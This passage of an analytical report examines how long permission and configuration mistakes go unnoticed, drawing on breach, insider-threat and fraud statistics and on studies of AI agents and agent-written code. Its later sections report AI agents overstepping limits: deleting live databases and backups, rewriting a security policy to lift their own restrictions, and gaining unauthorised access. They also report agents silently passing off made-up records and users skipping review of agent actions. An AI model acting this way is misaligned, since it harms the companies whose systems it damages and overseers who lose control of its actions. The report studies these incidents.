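The 183 days are a mean across three causes, so misconfigurations are only part of what the study timed. Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, gives the causes as malicious attacks (55%), human error (23%) and IT failures (22%). It is unclear whether the figure for misconfigurations alone would be higher or lower. An attacker who hides can go unnoticed for longer than a mistake in plain view, but an attacker eventually does something, such as copying data or demanding money, while a wrong permission may never produce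 any event.

The sample also includes only organisations that knew they had been breached, and the breaches involved between 2,590 and 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). A company with 500 employees that exposed its whole payroll would fall below the minimum.

Mandiant's median dwell time, the period an intruder is present before detection, is far shorter at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as remote IT workers. These workers are perhaps the closest case in the data to an unnoticed permission, because their employers granted the access and their logins look legitimate. Unlike Alice, though, they were actively deceiving their employers.

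In Mandiant's investigations, the organisation itself found the first evidence of an intrusion 52% of the time, an outside party reported it 34% of the time, and the attacker announced it in the other 14%. According to an article on longform.social, the median dwell time was nine days when the organisation noticed and 25 days when outsiders did. IBM's data also show internal teams identifying and containing breaches about 15% faster than external providers.

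Security tools found only about a third of the incidents in Check Point's survey, which covers cloud incidents in general. Users, third parties and audits found the rest. Verizon reports that security researchers are the most common discoverers of data stores put on the internet without proper access controls. When someone mistakenly publishes private data on a public server, customers typically discover it by searching for their own names.

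So outsiders seem to find many of the misconfigurations that enter the statistics. They can find only what is visible from outside, so the statistics probably include few cases like the payroll folder, or like the exposure at Meta, where staff had too much access. Finding an internal exposure depends on the company's own checks, or on an employee who comes across the data and reports it.

### Why the same mistakes can average one day or eight months

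These sources disagree partly because they calculate differently. A hypothetical company shows how large the effect can be. It makes 100 permission mistakes a year, spread evenly, and most last a day.

| How long the mistake lasts | Mistakes per year | Share of those open on a random day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90 | About 1 in 6 |
| 10 days | 9 | About 1 in 6 |
| 365 days | 1 | About 2 in 3 |

The median is one day, because more than half of the mistakes last that long. The mean is higher:

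(90 × 1 + 9 × 10 + 1 × 365) / 100 = 5.45 days

Suppose one mistake out of a hundred stays open for a year and accounts for two-thirds of the total time that all hundred are open. If nobody notices it and an administrator closes it by chance while deleting old groups, a study of detected mistakes leaves it out, and the mean for the other 99 is 1.8 days.

A researcher who scans the company on one random day gets a very different result, because a scan is more likely to catch long exposures. If n is the number of mistakes of each duration d, then:

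mean duration of the mistakes a scan finds = sum of (n × d²) / sum of (n × d) = 134,215 / 545 = 246 days

The four results range from 1 to 246 days, although all are for the same company in the same year. A vendor could honestly publish any of them as the typical duration.

The leaked keys are a snapshot of this sort. The sample omits keys that appeared and disappeared before September 2025, so the typical leaked key probably lasts less time than the sample suggests. But the researchers could measure only how long each key had been public so far, which understates how long the keys in the sample would have stayed up. On average, a random scan catches an exposure halfway through. Assuming that owners leak and remove keys at a steady rate, these keys might have stayed up for about two years in total if left alone.

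The thirteenfold gap between IBM's 183 days and Mandiant's 14 seems to arise at least partly because IBM reports a mean and Mandiant a median. Mandiant's data include some very long intrusions, which would raise a mean a great deal but barely move a median. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, lasted 393 days on average. The two studies also cover different incidents and collect their data differently, so the choice of average cannot account for the whole difference.

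Missing cases are harder to correct for. Verizon's dataset for the year has 1,757 incidents caused by errors such as misconfiguration and sending data to the wrong person, and in 1,750 of them an unauthorised party is confirmed to have received the data. That share, more than 99%, is implausibly high for all such mistakes. A mistake probably rarely enters the data unless it has done visible harm, so the dataset leaves out folders that someone quietly closed or that are still open.

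Verizon's eight-month figure for repair time comes from survival analysis, which follows problems from their discovery and records what share are still open at each later date. This partly corrects the bias in an average of completed repairs, which leaves out problems that nobody has fixed and so makes repairs look faster. The method could measure detection latency just as well, but the researcher would need to know about mistakes that their owners had not yet noticed. One way to get such data is to search old logs for changes that later turned out to be wrong.

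Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that the usual practice of keeping logs for 90 days leaves investigators unable to see how a long intrusion began. Likewise, if a company finds an open folder after a year and its logs cover only three months, nobody can say when the folder was opened or who opened it. The case then can't be counted in data on detection latency, and slow detections are the most likely to be left out this way.

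### Changes that break something and changes that only open access

The type of change probably matters more than any average. Two well-documented human mistakes are close to the two extremes.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, deliberately changed the permissions on one of its databases to make existing access explicit. The change caused a query that built a list for Cloudflare's bot-detection software to return duplicate rows. The list doubled and exceeded a limit in the software, which crashed, and websites around the world began showing error pages.

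According to Cloudflare's account of the outage, Cloudflare made the change at 11:05 UTC and the first errors appeared in customers' traffic at 11:28. An automatic test detected trouble at 11:31, 26 minutes after the change and three minutes after the first errors.

Cloudflare knew within half an hour that something was wrong, but needed about two and a half hours to trace the problem to the faulty list. The system rebuilt the list every five minutes, and because the permission change was reaching the database in stages, some versions were good and some bad. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. They did not concentrate on the list until about 13:37. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all systems were working normally by 17:06.

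In May 2023, Toyota disclosed that a subsidiary, Toyota Connected, had misconfigured a cloud environment and publicly exposed data on about 2.15 million customers in Japan, including timestamped vehicle locations. By Toyota's account, the exposure lasted from 6 November 2013 to 17 April 2023, almost nine and a half years. The cars and online services kept working throughout, so customers had no malfunction to report.

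Toyota then searched the subsidiary's other cloud environments and announced more exposures later the same month. One, affecting about 260,000 customers in Japan, had begun in February 2015. It had also gone unnoticed, in this case for eight years, but the search found it within weeks. Toyota said it had found no evidence that anyone had misused the data, although misuse would be hard to rule out for the whole period.

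These cases are extreme and famous, so they cannot show how large the difference usually is. Disruptive changes are common. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey reported by CIO Dive, roughly two-thirds of businesses had had at least one outage of a critical application in the past year because of a misconfigured security policy. AlgoSec, which sells software for managing such policies, paid for the survey, but respondents are at least likely to remember an outage. A survey cannot count the folders that are open without respondents' knowledge.

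The contrast also helps explain why permissions drift towards too much access. When a person or program has too little access, something fails and somebody asks for a fix, as Alice did. Nobody complains about having too much, so surplus permissions accumulate until somebody looks for them. This fits Andrew's finding that weak access controls become more common as organisations grow, while most other kinds of misconfiguration become rarer.

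## What do insider-threat data say about changes made by authorised people?

When an employee opens the payroll folder with her own login and a permission the company gave her, an identity check raises no alarm. An agent with its own account passes the same check. At Meta, the employee who followed the agent's advice presumably also had permission to make the change.

Security specialists use the term "insider" for an employee or contractor who harms an organisation through legitimate access, usually including people who do so by mistake. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) describes malicious insiders as harder to detect than outside attackers because they may have wider access to confidential data.

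The most quoted figure on insiders comes from the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026). Its sponsor, DTEX, benefits if insiders look costly, because it sells software that monitors behaviour inside organisations. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, covers fraud by employees, managers and owners. That study is independent of DTEX. *Notifiable data breaches report January to June 2024* (2024), from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, covers breaches that organisations must report by law.

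| Source | Sponsor | Sample | Time measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon Institute | DTEX | 7,490 insider incidents at 354 organisations, 2025 | Containing an incident | Mean 67 days |
| ACFE | ACFE | 2,402 fraud cases, investigated January 2024 to September 2025 | Start of the fraud to its detection | Median 12 months |
| OAIC | Australian government | 156 breaches caused by human error, January to June 2024 | Breach to the organisation's awareness of it | 62% within 10 days, 26% after more than 30 |

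### The 67-day average

For the 2026 study, the Ponemon Institute interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations, all of which had experienced at least one material insider incident. These organisations took 67 days on average to contain an incident, and contained only 13% of incidents in under 30 days. The research ended in September 2025, according to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026).

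Earlier editions mostly found longer times. Security Magazine reported an average of more than two months in 2018. The Ponemon Institute's *Cost of Insider Threats* (2020), which used 2019 interviews at 204 organisations, found an average of 77 days. The average had risen to 86 days by 2023 and fell to 81 in the next edition. DTEX's *Ponemon Cybersecurity Report* (2025) called this the first fall since the series began.

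The share of incidents contained in under 30 days was also 13% in 2019, when the mean containment time was ten days longer. Organisations seem to have shortened some longer incidents without containing a larger share within 30 days. The sample also grew by almost three-quarters between the two editions, so part of the change may come from differences in which organisations took part.

DTEX's chief technology officer, Raj Koo, told Help Net Security (*The $19.5 million insider risk problem*) that monitoring and educating employees, instead of simply blocking AI tools, cuts containment time from 81 days to 67. But those figures are averages for all organisations in two successive years, not for organisations with and without that approach. DTEX's figures for insider-risk programmes don't support his claim either. The Ponemon Institute's *2025 Ponemon Insider Threat Report* (2025) reported that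 81% of organisations had such a programme, and the 2026 study reported 63%. If the two questions were the same, programmes became less common while containment became faster.

It is also unclear how much of the 67 days, if any, is detection latency. The Ponemon Institute's 2020 edition defines containment as activities that stop an incident or reduce its severity, such as shutting down vulnerable applications, but does not say when the count of days begins.

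The 67-day insider figure probably measures only the time after detection, something like repair time, because it is close to the 64 days that IBM's breach study gives for containment alone and far from the study's total of 247 days. Even repair time is very different in the payroll case, because an administrator can restore one permission in minutes once somebody knows it is wrong.

The numbers are also less exact than they look. The 2020 edition says that its sample was not scientific and probably leaned towards companies with mature security programmes. Interviewees estimated costs instead of supplying accounting records, and the researchers scaled up four weeks of costs to a year. That edition also gives the number of participating companies as 507 in its limitations section and 204 everywhere else. The 2026 study reports 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, which is about 21 each, but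 gives the average as 25.4.

The study also found that annual insider costs averaged $14.2 million where containment took less than 30 days and $21.9 million where it took more than 90. Organisation size could explain some of that gap. Organisations with more than 75,000 staff spent $28.4 million a year, compared with $8.9 million for those with fewer than 500, and large organisations may well take longer to contain an incident.

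### Negligence and the 53% figure

Negligence is the category in the study closest to Alice's mistake, and its share is usually given as 53%. For 2025, the Ponemon Institute attributes 53% of incidents to negligence, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to stolen credentials. Negligence also accounts for 53% of the cost, or $10.3 million of the $19.5 million that insider incidents cost an average organisation each year. Using average incident counts (13.8 out of 25.4), negligence's share of incidents is 54%.

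Negligence used to account for a much larger share of incidents than of their cost. In 2019, it caused 63% of incidents but 40% of the cost, because the average negligent incident cost $307,111, less than half as much as the average malicious one. By 2025, the average negligent incident cost $747,107, slightly more than the average malicious one.

Neither share helps much with timing. The institute's summary of the 2026 study gives no containment time for negligence alone, and nor does the 2020 edition. The 67 days combine honest mistakes with deliberate harm and with outsiders who stole an employee's login, and very different times for negligence would fit that average:

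- If negligent incidents took 30 days on average, the others would have taken about 109.
- If negligent incidents took 90 days, the others would have taken about 41.

### How long employee fraud goes unnoticed

ACFE's data measure detection latency. The association asks certified fraud examiners to describe cases they have investigated, and counts a fraud's duration from its start until somebody detects it. The median was 12 months. Organisations detected a third of the frauds within six months, but 5% lasted more than five years.

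All of these cases are what ACFE calls occupational fraud, in which people use their jobs to enrich themselves by deliberately misusing their employer's resources. A typical example is an employee who approves invoices from a fake supplier. The employee is entitled to approve invoices, just as Alice is entitled to change permissions, so someone has to notice that this particular use of that authority was wrong.

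People, rather than software, usually detect fraud first. Tips revealed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audits found another 15% and management reviews 13%. Frauds found through surveillance had lasted a median of six months, and those found by automated monitoring of transactions or data had lasted seven. The median was 12 months for frauds revealed by tips and 24 for those the police reported to the organisation.

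Comparing frauds by how they were discovered makes monitoring look better than it is, though. If software catches some frauds early and misses the rest, the missed ones run on until a tip or an audit reveals them, and their long durations count towards the figures for tips and audits. A fairer comparison includes all frauds, however they were discovered. Their median duration was nine months at organisations with proactive data monitoring and 16 months at those without.

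Monitoring may not have caused that seven-month gap. A written code of conduct was associated with a similar difference, 12 months against 18, although a document cannot detect anything. More likely, organisations that take fraud seriously adopt many controls at once, so the difference measured for each control includes the effects of the others.

Organisations with and without data monitoring also differ in other ways. Only 17% of those with fewer than 100 employees monitored their data, compared with 58% of larger ones. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months, compared with 23 months for those by owners and executives, perhaps because people at the top can overrule or avoid the checks. If small firms have more frauds by owners, their frauds would last longer whether or not they monitored their data. The median in banking and financial services was also only eight months,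 but banks may be more likely to monitor their data, and missing money may be easier to spot there anyway. ACFE does not adjust its comparison for these differences, and describes controls only as "associated with" faster detection.

Monitoring probably helps, because it gives an organisation a chance to notice a fraud that nobody reports, but the ACFE data can't show how many of the seven months it saves. The data are even less informative about permissions, because a program that looks for duplicate invoices would not notice an open folder.

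### Where the comparison with insiders fails

People who make changes on AI advice have valid access, as insiders do. Their intent matches only that of insiders who made honest mistakes, which excludes all of ACFE's cases because they are frauds. In 89% of those cases, the fraudster also took steps to hide the fraud, most often by creating false documents. OAIC describes another deliberate case, in which a health service provider's employee looked up more than 20,000 people's records over two years and sold personal information to an outsider. Alice doesn't hide her change, which is in the audit log under her own name, and she would explain it to anyone who asked.

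This suggests that her mistake should come to light sooner than a fraud, but other differences suggest the opposite. ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign, such as refusing to take holidays or being unusually close to a supplier or customer. Alice believes she has fixed a report, so she behaves normally. Frauds also tend to continue, and each false invoice gives the organisation another chance to notice. Alice's change leaves one log entry, and no money goes missing. The 12-month median for fraud is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how long an open folder could go undetected.

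Even the negligent insiders in the Ponemon Institute's study are only partly comparable to administrators who make changes on AI advice. The study's examples include employees who leave devices unsecured, ignore policies on confidential information or forget to install updates. An administrator who checks with an AI assistant before making a change may have been trying to be careful.

AI agents have legitimate access, as insiders do, but organisations may not monitor them the same way. According to DTEX, only 19% of organisations in the 2026 study class AI agents as equivalent to human insiders, and nearly half report little or no visibility into what agents do. These figures are self-reported, and DTEX sells such visibility. If they are roughly right, even the times for human insiders could be too optimistic for agents.

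### Honest mistakes reported in Australia

The nearest comparison is the human-error group in OAIC's data, which excludes fraud and stolen credentials. The data measure detection latency directly, as the time from the breach until the organisation becomes aware of it. Organisations noticed 62% of the group's 156 breaches within ten days and took more than 30 days to notice 26%.

A smaller Australian scheme had similar results. According to FST Media's *NSW IPC releases first report on data breaches scheme*, public bodies in New South Wales reported 52 breaches in about seven months. Human error played a part in 79% of the breaches, and the organisations discovered about 64% of all 52 within ten days.

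OAIC's data are weak evidence that honest mistakes come to light sooner than attacks. In those data, 32% of malicious or criminal breaches took more than 30 days to notice, compared with 26% of human-error breaches, but federal agencies could account for the whole difference. The agencies took more than 30 days to notice 87% of their 63 breaches, and about 41 of the 63 involved deception such as impersonating a customer, which OAIC classes as malicious. Without those 41, the share of malicious breaches that took more than 30 days to notice would be at most about 26%, the same as for human error. Malicious insiders caused only 28 of the 354 malicious breaches, so the comparison is also of little use for judging how quickly their actions are noticed.

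The bigger problem for the payroll case is that the human-error group covers a different kind of mistake. The most common, with 60 breaches, was sending an email to the wrong person. Senders often notice this as soon as the message has gone, and if they don't, the recipient may tell them. OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024* (2025) defines human error as "an unintended action by an individual". Alice meant to grant the access but was wrong about its effect, so she has no reason to check it again, and none of her colleagues receives an unexpected message.

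Another 37 breaches involved the unintended release or publication of written information. This category could include a folder made public by accident, but OAIC doesn't separately report how long breaches in this category took to notice. About 40 of the 156 human-error breaches took more than 30 days to notice, and anywhere from none to all 37 of the unintended releases could be among them.

Two of OAIC's examples are much more like the payroll folder case. At a health service provider, an employee accidentally made a folder public while uploading a patient referral. Another organisation made a storage bucket public while a partner was developing an app, then forgot to make it private again before customers started uploading identity documents. Both organisations learned of the mistake from an outside security researcher. OAIC does not say how long the folder or the bucket was public.

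The human-error figures also cover only breaches that organisations noticed, judged likely to cause serious harm and reported. They date from early 2024, when few administrators could have handed such changes to an AI agent, so they are not direct evidence about AI. For wrong permissions, the share noticed within ten days is probably lower than 62%, and the share that took more than a month is probably higher than 26%. A company could reasonably use the figures as an optimistic case when planning its checks, but not as an estimate of how long a folder like Alice's would stay open.

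## Are changes involving AI noticed sooner or later than others?

No published study appears to compare detection latency for AI-originated changes with that for similar changes people made on their own. Indirect evidence suggests that people notice the most destructive mistakes quickly, whether an agent or a person made them, because something stops working. A silent permission change may go unnoticed for longer if an agent made it while nobody was watching, but no source quantifies the difference.

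To compare detection times, a researcher would need to know when each bad change took effect, when somebody recognised it and whether an AI was behind it. Many companies can't tell whether an AI was involved. In most default logging setups, an agent's activity looks the same as a person's, according to *CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks all shipped agentic SOC tools* (2026).

The researcher would also have to compare the same kinds of mistakes. Suppose people notice a disruptive mistake after one hour and a silent one after 100 days, whoever made it, and that agents make a larger share of disruptive mistakes:

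| Who made the mistakes | Disruptive | Silent | Mean latency | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 80% | 80 days | 100 days |
| Agents | 60% | 40% | 40 days | 1 hour |

An open payroll folder would stay open for 100 days whether or not an agent made the mistake. A study that ignored the type of mistake would still conclude that agents' mistakes are noticed far sooner.

### Studies of agent-written code

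The closest research is on program code, where a public history shows who changed each line and when. A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's developers merge or reject. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) measured how long each of 854,139 lines of code stayed in place before somebody changed it. The lines came from merged pull requests by agents and people in 215 open-source projects.

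Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to stay unchanged longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works autonomously, the result depended on the statistical method. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. But developers often change many lines of a project at once. After the researchers allowed for this, only three of the analyses showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

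Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because developers change lines to add features as well as to fix errors, and a line may survive only because nobody has noticed that it is wrong. Xia and Miller tried to separate these reasons in an earlier study, which Rahman and colleagues summarise. They found that agent and human lines lasted about equally long, but that developers corrected agent lines at about one and a half times the rate of human lines. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the result for corrections depended on how they classified the reason for each change.

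*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at files in which a person had fixed a bug, and checked who had made the previous change. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had made those previous changes 0.33 times as often as its share of all changes would predict. For two other agents, the figures were 0.38 and 0.56. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found no link between agents' pull requests and a higher risk of defects. However, it identified bug fixes by keywords, and Rahman and colleagues found that keyword rules agree poorly with human judgements of why a developer changed some code.

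The low ratio could mean that agents write fewer bugs or that their bugs take longer to find. These studies can't distinguish between the two because they count only bugs that somebody has already fixed. If bugs in agent-written code took twice as long to find, fewer of them would be in the data, and agents would look more reliable than they are.

### Cyera's review of public incidents

Incident reports are more relevant because many describe agents that changed live systems. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 on behalf of Cyera, which sells data-security software. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers and online discussions. They used the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases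 as relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system directly harmed a company's live systems with no attacker involved.

They sorted the cases by impact:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Access-control failures, including agents that bypassed restrictions | 59 |
| Exposure of data or secrets | 22 |
| Damage | 137 |
| *of which* deletion of data or code | 65 |
| *of which* disruption | 30 |
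| *of which* silent integrity failures | 23 |
| *of which* financial harm | 19 |

The three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither the 188 cases nor the 344. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Their chart, which also doesn't match their text, shows 69 deletions, 30 disruptions, 29 silent failures and 10 cases of financial harm, for a total of 138. The counts are good enough to show that deletion is the largest group of damage cases, but small differences between categories mean little.

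Not every case is a change that originated with AI. In one exposure, 3.7 million customer records from a customer-service chatbot at Sears, a US retailer, were open to the public. Halamish and Tokarev describe a publicly accessible database or interface behind the chatbot, which a person may well have configured.

The review has no figures for how long any of the problems went unnoticed, but most of the damage was of a kind that people tend to notice. In 114 of the 137 damage cases, the agent deleted something, disrupted a service or cost somebody money. The other 23 were silent failures, such as an agent passing off made-up records as real or undoing a colleague's work without telling anyone.

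Agents probably cause a larger share of silent failures than that. A mistake enters a public database only if somebody notices it, realises that an AI was responsible and tells the public. People notice a deleted database at once, and an angry customer or founder often tells the public. A company that finds an overly broad permission during an internal check has little reason to announce it. Halamish and Tokarev write that incidents that leave no trace are "almost certainly undercounted".

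Recent growth makes this problem worse. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, as companies adopted autonomous coding tools. Their data end in May 2026, so the busiest period lasted about six months. If agents made mistakes at a steady rate during those months, a mistake that takes d months to notice could be in the data only if it happened at least d months before the end:

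share of mistakes noticed in time = (6 − d) / 6

The data could then include five-sixths of the mistakes that take a month to notice, half of those that take three months and none of those that take six months or more. The leaked keys that Demir and colleagues found had been public for a year on average. If agents had begun making such mistakes in December 2025, a review ending in May 2026 would have missed most of them. An average latency calculated from these incidents would therefore be too low and not directly comparable with averages for human mistakes, which researchers have had many years to find.

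### Three cases and what is known of their timing

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption to one system after engineers let Kiro, its AI coding tool, make changes. This account comes from four people familiar with the matter, cited in the Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. They said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

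Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It called the interruption brief but gave no duration. It said the problem affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. In a statement to Capacity, Amazon said that region was in mainland China (*AWS outage linked to its own AI tools*, 2026). Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage.

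The two accounts of the December disruption are compatible. Amazon does not specifically deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment, and an agent can delete only what its permissions allow. According to LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026), Amazon maintains that the agent had broader permissions than the engineers expected. Amazon has an interest in blaming the role rather than the product it sells, but a person with the same role could also have deleted the environment.

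Neither account gives a detection time, and the 13 hours include repair time. Amazon said it received no customer inquiries, so its own engineers or monitoring tools presumably detected the problem.

The role's misconfiguration has its own detection latency. Somebody had given the role too much access at an earlier, unknown date, and the engineers apparently learned of this only when Kiro used that access to delete a live system. An agent could therefore reveal excessive permissions sooner than a person would if it tries more of the actions open to it.

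In April 2026, an agent from the coding company Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The deletion took about nine seconds, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Halamish and Tokarev say the agent also deleted the backups. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, described 30 hours of chaos, but he and the company's infrastructure provider, Railway, later said the data had been restored.

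Again, nobody has published how long it took anyone to notice the deletion. It was probably a small part of the 30 hours, because a company whose software depends on a database soon notices that the database is gone. Fast detection also doesn't always help. An alert one minute after the deletion would have come 51 seconds too late to stop it, whereas an alert one minute after Alice opened the payroll folder could have prevented almost all of the exposure.

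**The rewritten security policy, disclosed in March 2026.** This is the only one of the three cases in which an agent reportedly changed a setting and everything kept working. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, described it at the RSA security conference. In VentureBeat's (2026) account, an AI agent belonging to the chief executive of a Fortune 50 company lacked the permissions to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. The agent passed every identity check, and the company discovered the change by accident.

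SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the company gave the agent the policy and the agent quickly edited it to escape the restrictions. Neither article names the company, dates the incident, or reports how long the change stayed in place. CrowdStrike sells software that monitors agents, so Kurtz benefits from the story. The evidence is an anecdote that nobody outside the company can check.

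If the anecdote is accurate, it resembles the payroll case. The agent lacked permission for the task but must have had permission to edit the policy, so its login raised no alarm. No service failed, and the company found the change only by luck. But a person with the same access could have made the same edit, and the company might have found that by luck too.

Some incidents involving AI take a long time to detect. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One case went undetected for months. These were intrusions, not configuration mistakes by an authorised agent, so their detection times can't be applied to permission changes. By contrast, the exposure at Meta after an employee followed an agent's advice lasted about two hours.

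### How safe AI-written settings are

How often AI produces unsafe settings affects how many there are to find, but does not show how long they go unnoticed. Researchers can measure that frequency by asking a language model to write a template, such as a Terraform file, and running security scanners on it.

In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) gave 100 such tasks to 12 model configurations, including versions of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shaw then ran three scanners on the 1,196 resulting templates and on 634 templates written by people. Among templates of similar size, the models' templates had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human ones.

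Part of that gap arises because 52 of the 100 tasks specified an insecure setting, such as a server with an open login port, so a model that followed the instructions produced a finding. When Shaw excluded those tasks, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times as many findings as the human templates. The best test of a model's default behavior would be the 15 tasks that described a function without mentioning security, but Shaw considers them too few to support a conclusion.

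The comparison may also make human-written configurations look safer than they usually are. Shaw took the human templates from three public collections of reference and production-style infrastructure, whose contributors may have prepared them more carefully than an administrator prepares an urgent fix. A finding is also not necessarily a serious hole, since two of the three scanners grade severity and about half of the findings they graded were low or purely informational.

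Vargas, Mansilhao and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, varied the amount of security guidance in the instructions. Almost no templates passed when the instructions didn't mention security. Claude Opus 4's passes on the more lenient of two scanners rose from 4 out of 134 to 124 when the instructions named the specific rules to follow. GPT-5.4 went from 2 passes out of 141 to 51 with general security advice, but fell back to 24 with detailed instructions. A template failed the stricter scanner if it broke a single rule, and the study had no human templates for comparison, so the low pass rates don't show that people would have done better.

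Newer models have replaced the strongest ones in both experiments, so the results describe the recent past. The models also wrote each template without access to the company's existing settings. An agent working on Alice's problem today could look up a group's members before granting the group access, but it might not do so unless asked.

Ordinary scanners found all of these problems, so a company that runs the same scanners can catch such mistakes before deployment, whoever wrote the template. Neither experiment covers a mistake like Alice's, where the error is in who belongs to an internal group.

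Shaw found the widest gap in the smallest templates. Those that declared a single resource had 4.9 times as many findings as their human counterparts, but for templates with 20 or more resources the ratio was 1.4, and that difference could have been due to chance. Shaw argues that the gap is therefore widest where reviewers look least, since they tend to scrutinise large changes and approve small ones, such as a five-line storage bucket, with little checking. The study did not measure reviewers' behaviour, but the argument is plausible, and the payroll fix was also a very small change.

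### How closely people check

Someone who reads a proposed change carefully may stop it, and even if they approve it by mistake, they know that it happened. Recent studies suggest that many people pay less attention than this to an AI agent's actions.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who review code carefully evidently don't always review actions the same way, and a permission change may reach the user as an action, with no code to review. Among developers who were aware of an incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Awareness may not have caused this difference, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve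 more actions.

Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that had mishandled files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A permission prompt can also leave out the effect of a change. Alice might see the name of a group and the words "read access", but not that the group contains the entire staff.

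Anthropic's usage data show the same tendency on a larger scale. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a February 2026 study of Claude Code found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Growing carelessness may not fully explain this. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints text from the study, includes Anthropic's caution that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default. Some users may have wanted it to act more independently from the start and only later found the setting. People who dislike working with agents may also give up long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

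Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. If so, users notice some mistakes within seconds because they are watching. The figures don't show how many interruptions were about mistakes, or how many mistakes users missed.

By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The new default uses an automatic classifier to screen the agent's actions. Anthropic says its own and outside research suggests that this is safer than how a typical user handles prompts. Although Anthropic sells the product, the claim is plausible given how people handle prompts. But the new default also means that in many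 sessions no person sees a change when the agent makes it.

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 people who make decisions on IT and security. Of these, 70% said AI could now act where it had needed a person's approval a year earlier, and about three in ten would let an agent change a live system with nobody checking its work. While 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% therefore claimed visibility without being able to audit everything. An executive at Illumio, which sells software for containing attacks, comments on the results in the article, so a commercial interest is likely. The survey measures opinions and has no detection times, but respondents had little reason to understate their ability to audit.

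### What could lengthen detection, and what could shorten it

The plainest reason to expect longer delays is the volume of changes. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and classified 17% as mainly for operating software. That is about 68,000 sessions, though many of them may not have changed any settings. If agents make more changes and the same analysts handle the alerts, each alert waits longer, including alerts about changes made by people.

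An agent's mistakes can also look convincing. Shaw cites earlier user studies in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about it. Those studies used models that are now obsolete, so the effect on security may have changed. The confidence still matters for latency, because an administrator who is sure that a fix is right has little reason to check it again.

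The effect of weaker memory is harder to judge because it could speed up or delay detection. When Alice works out a permission change herself, she knows which group she chose and why, so a chance remark the next week about who belongs to that group might make her realise her mistake. If an agent changed the permission as one of a hundred automatic steps, she may never have known about it, in which case the remark would not alert her. Such remarks may be one of the few ways to detect a silent change.

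Suppose, however, that an alert does reach an analyst, who asks Alice about the change. Her honest explanation might lead the analyst to close the alert. But if an agent made the change under her name without her knowledge, she can't explain it. An unexplained permission change in an administrator's account looks like a break-in, so the analyst is likely to investigate at once. Her ignorance would then shorten the detection latency, but only at a company that had set up the alert.

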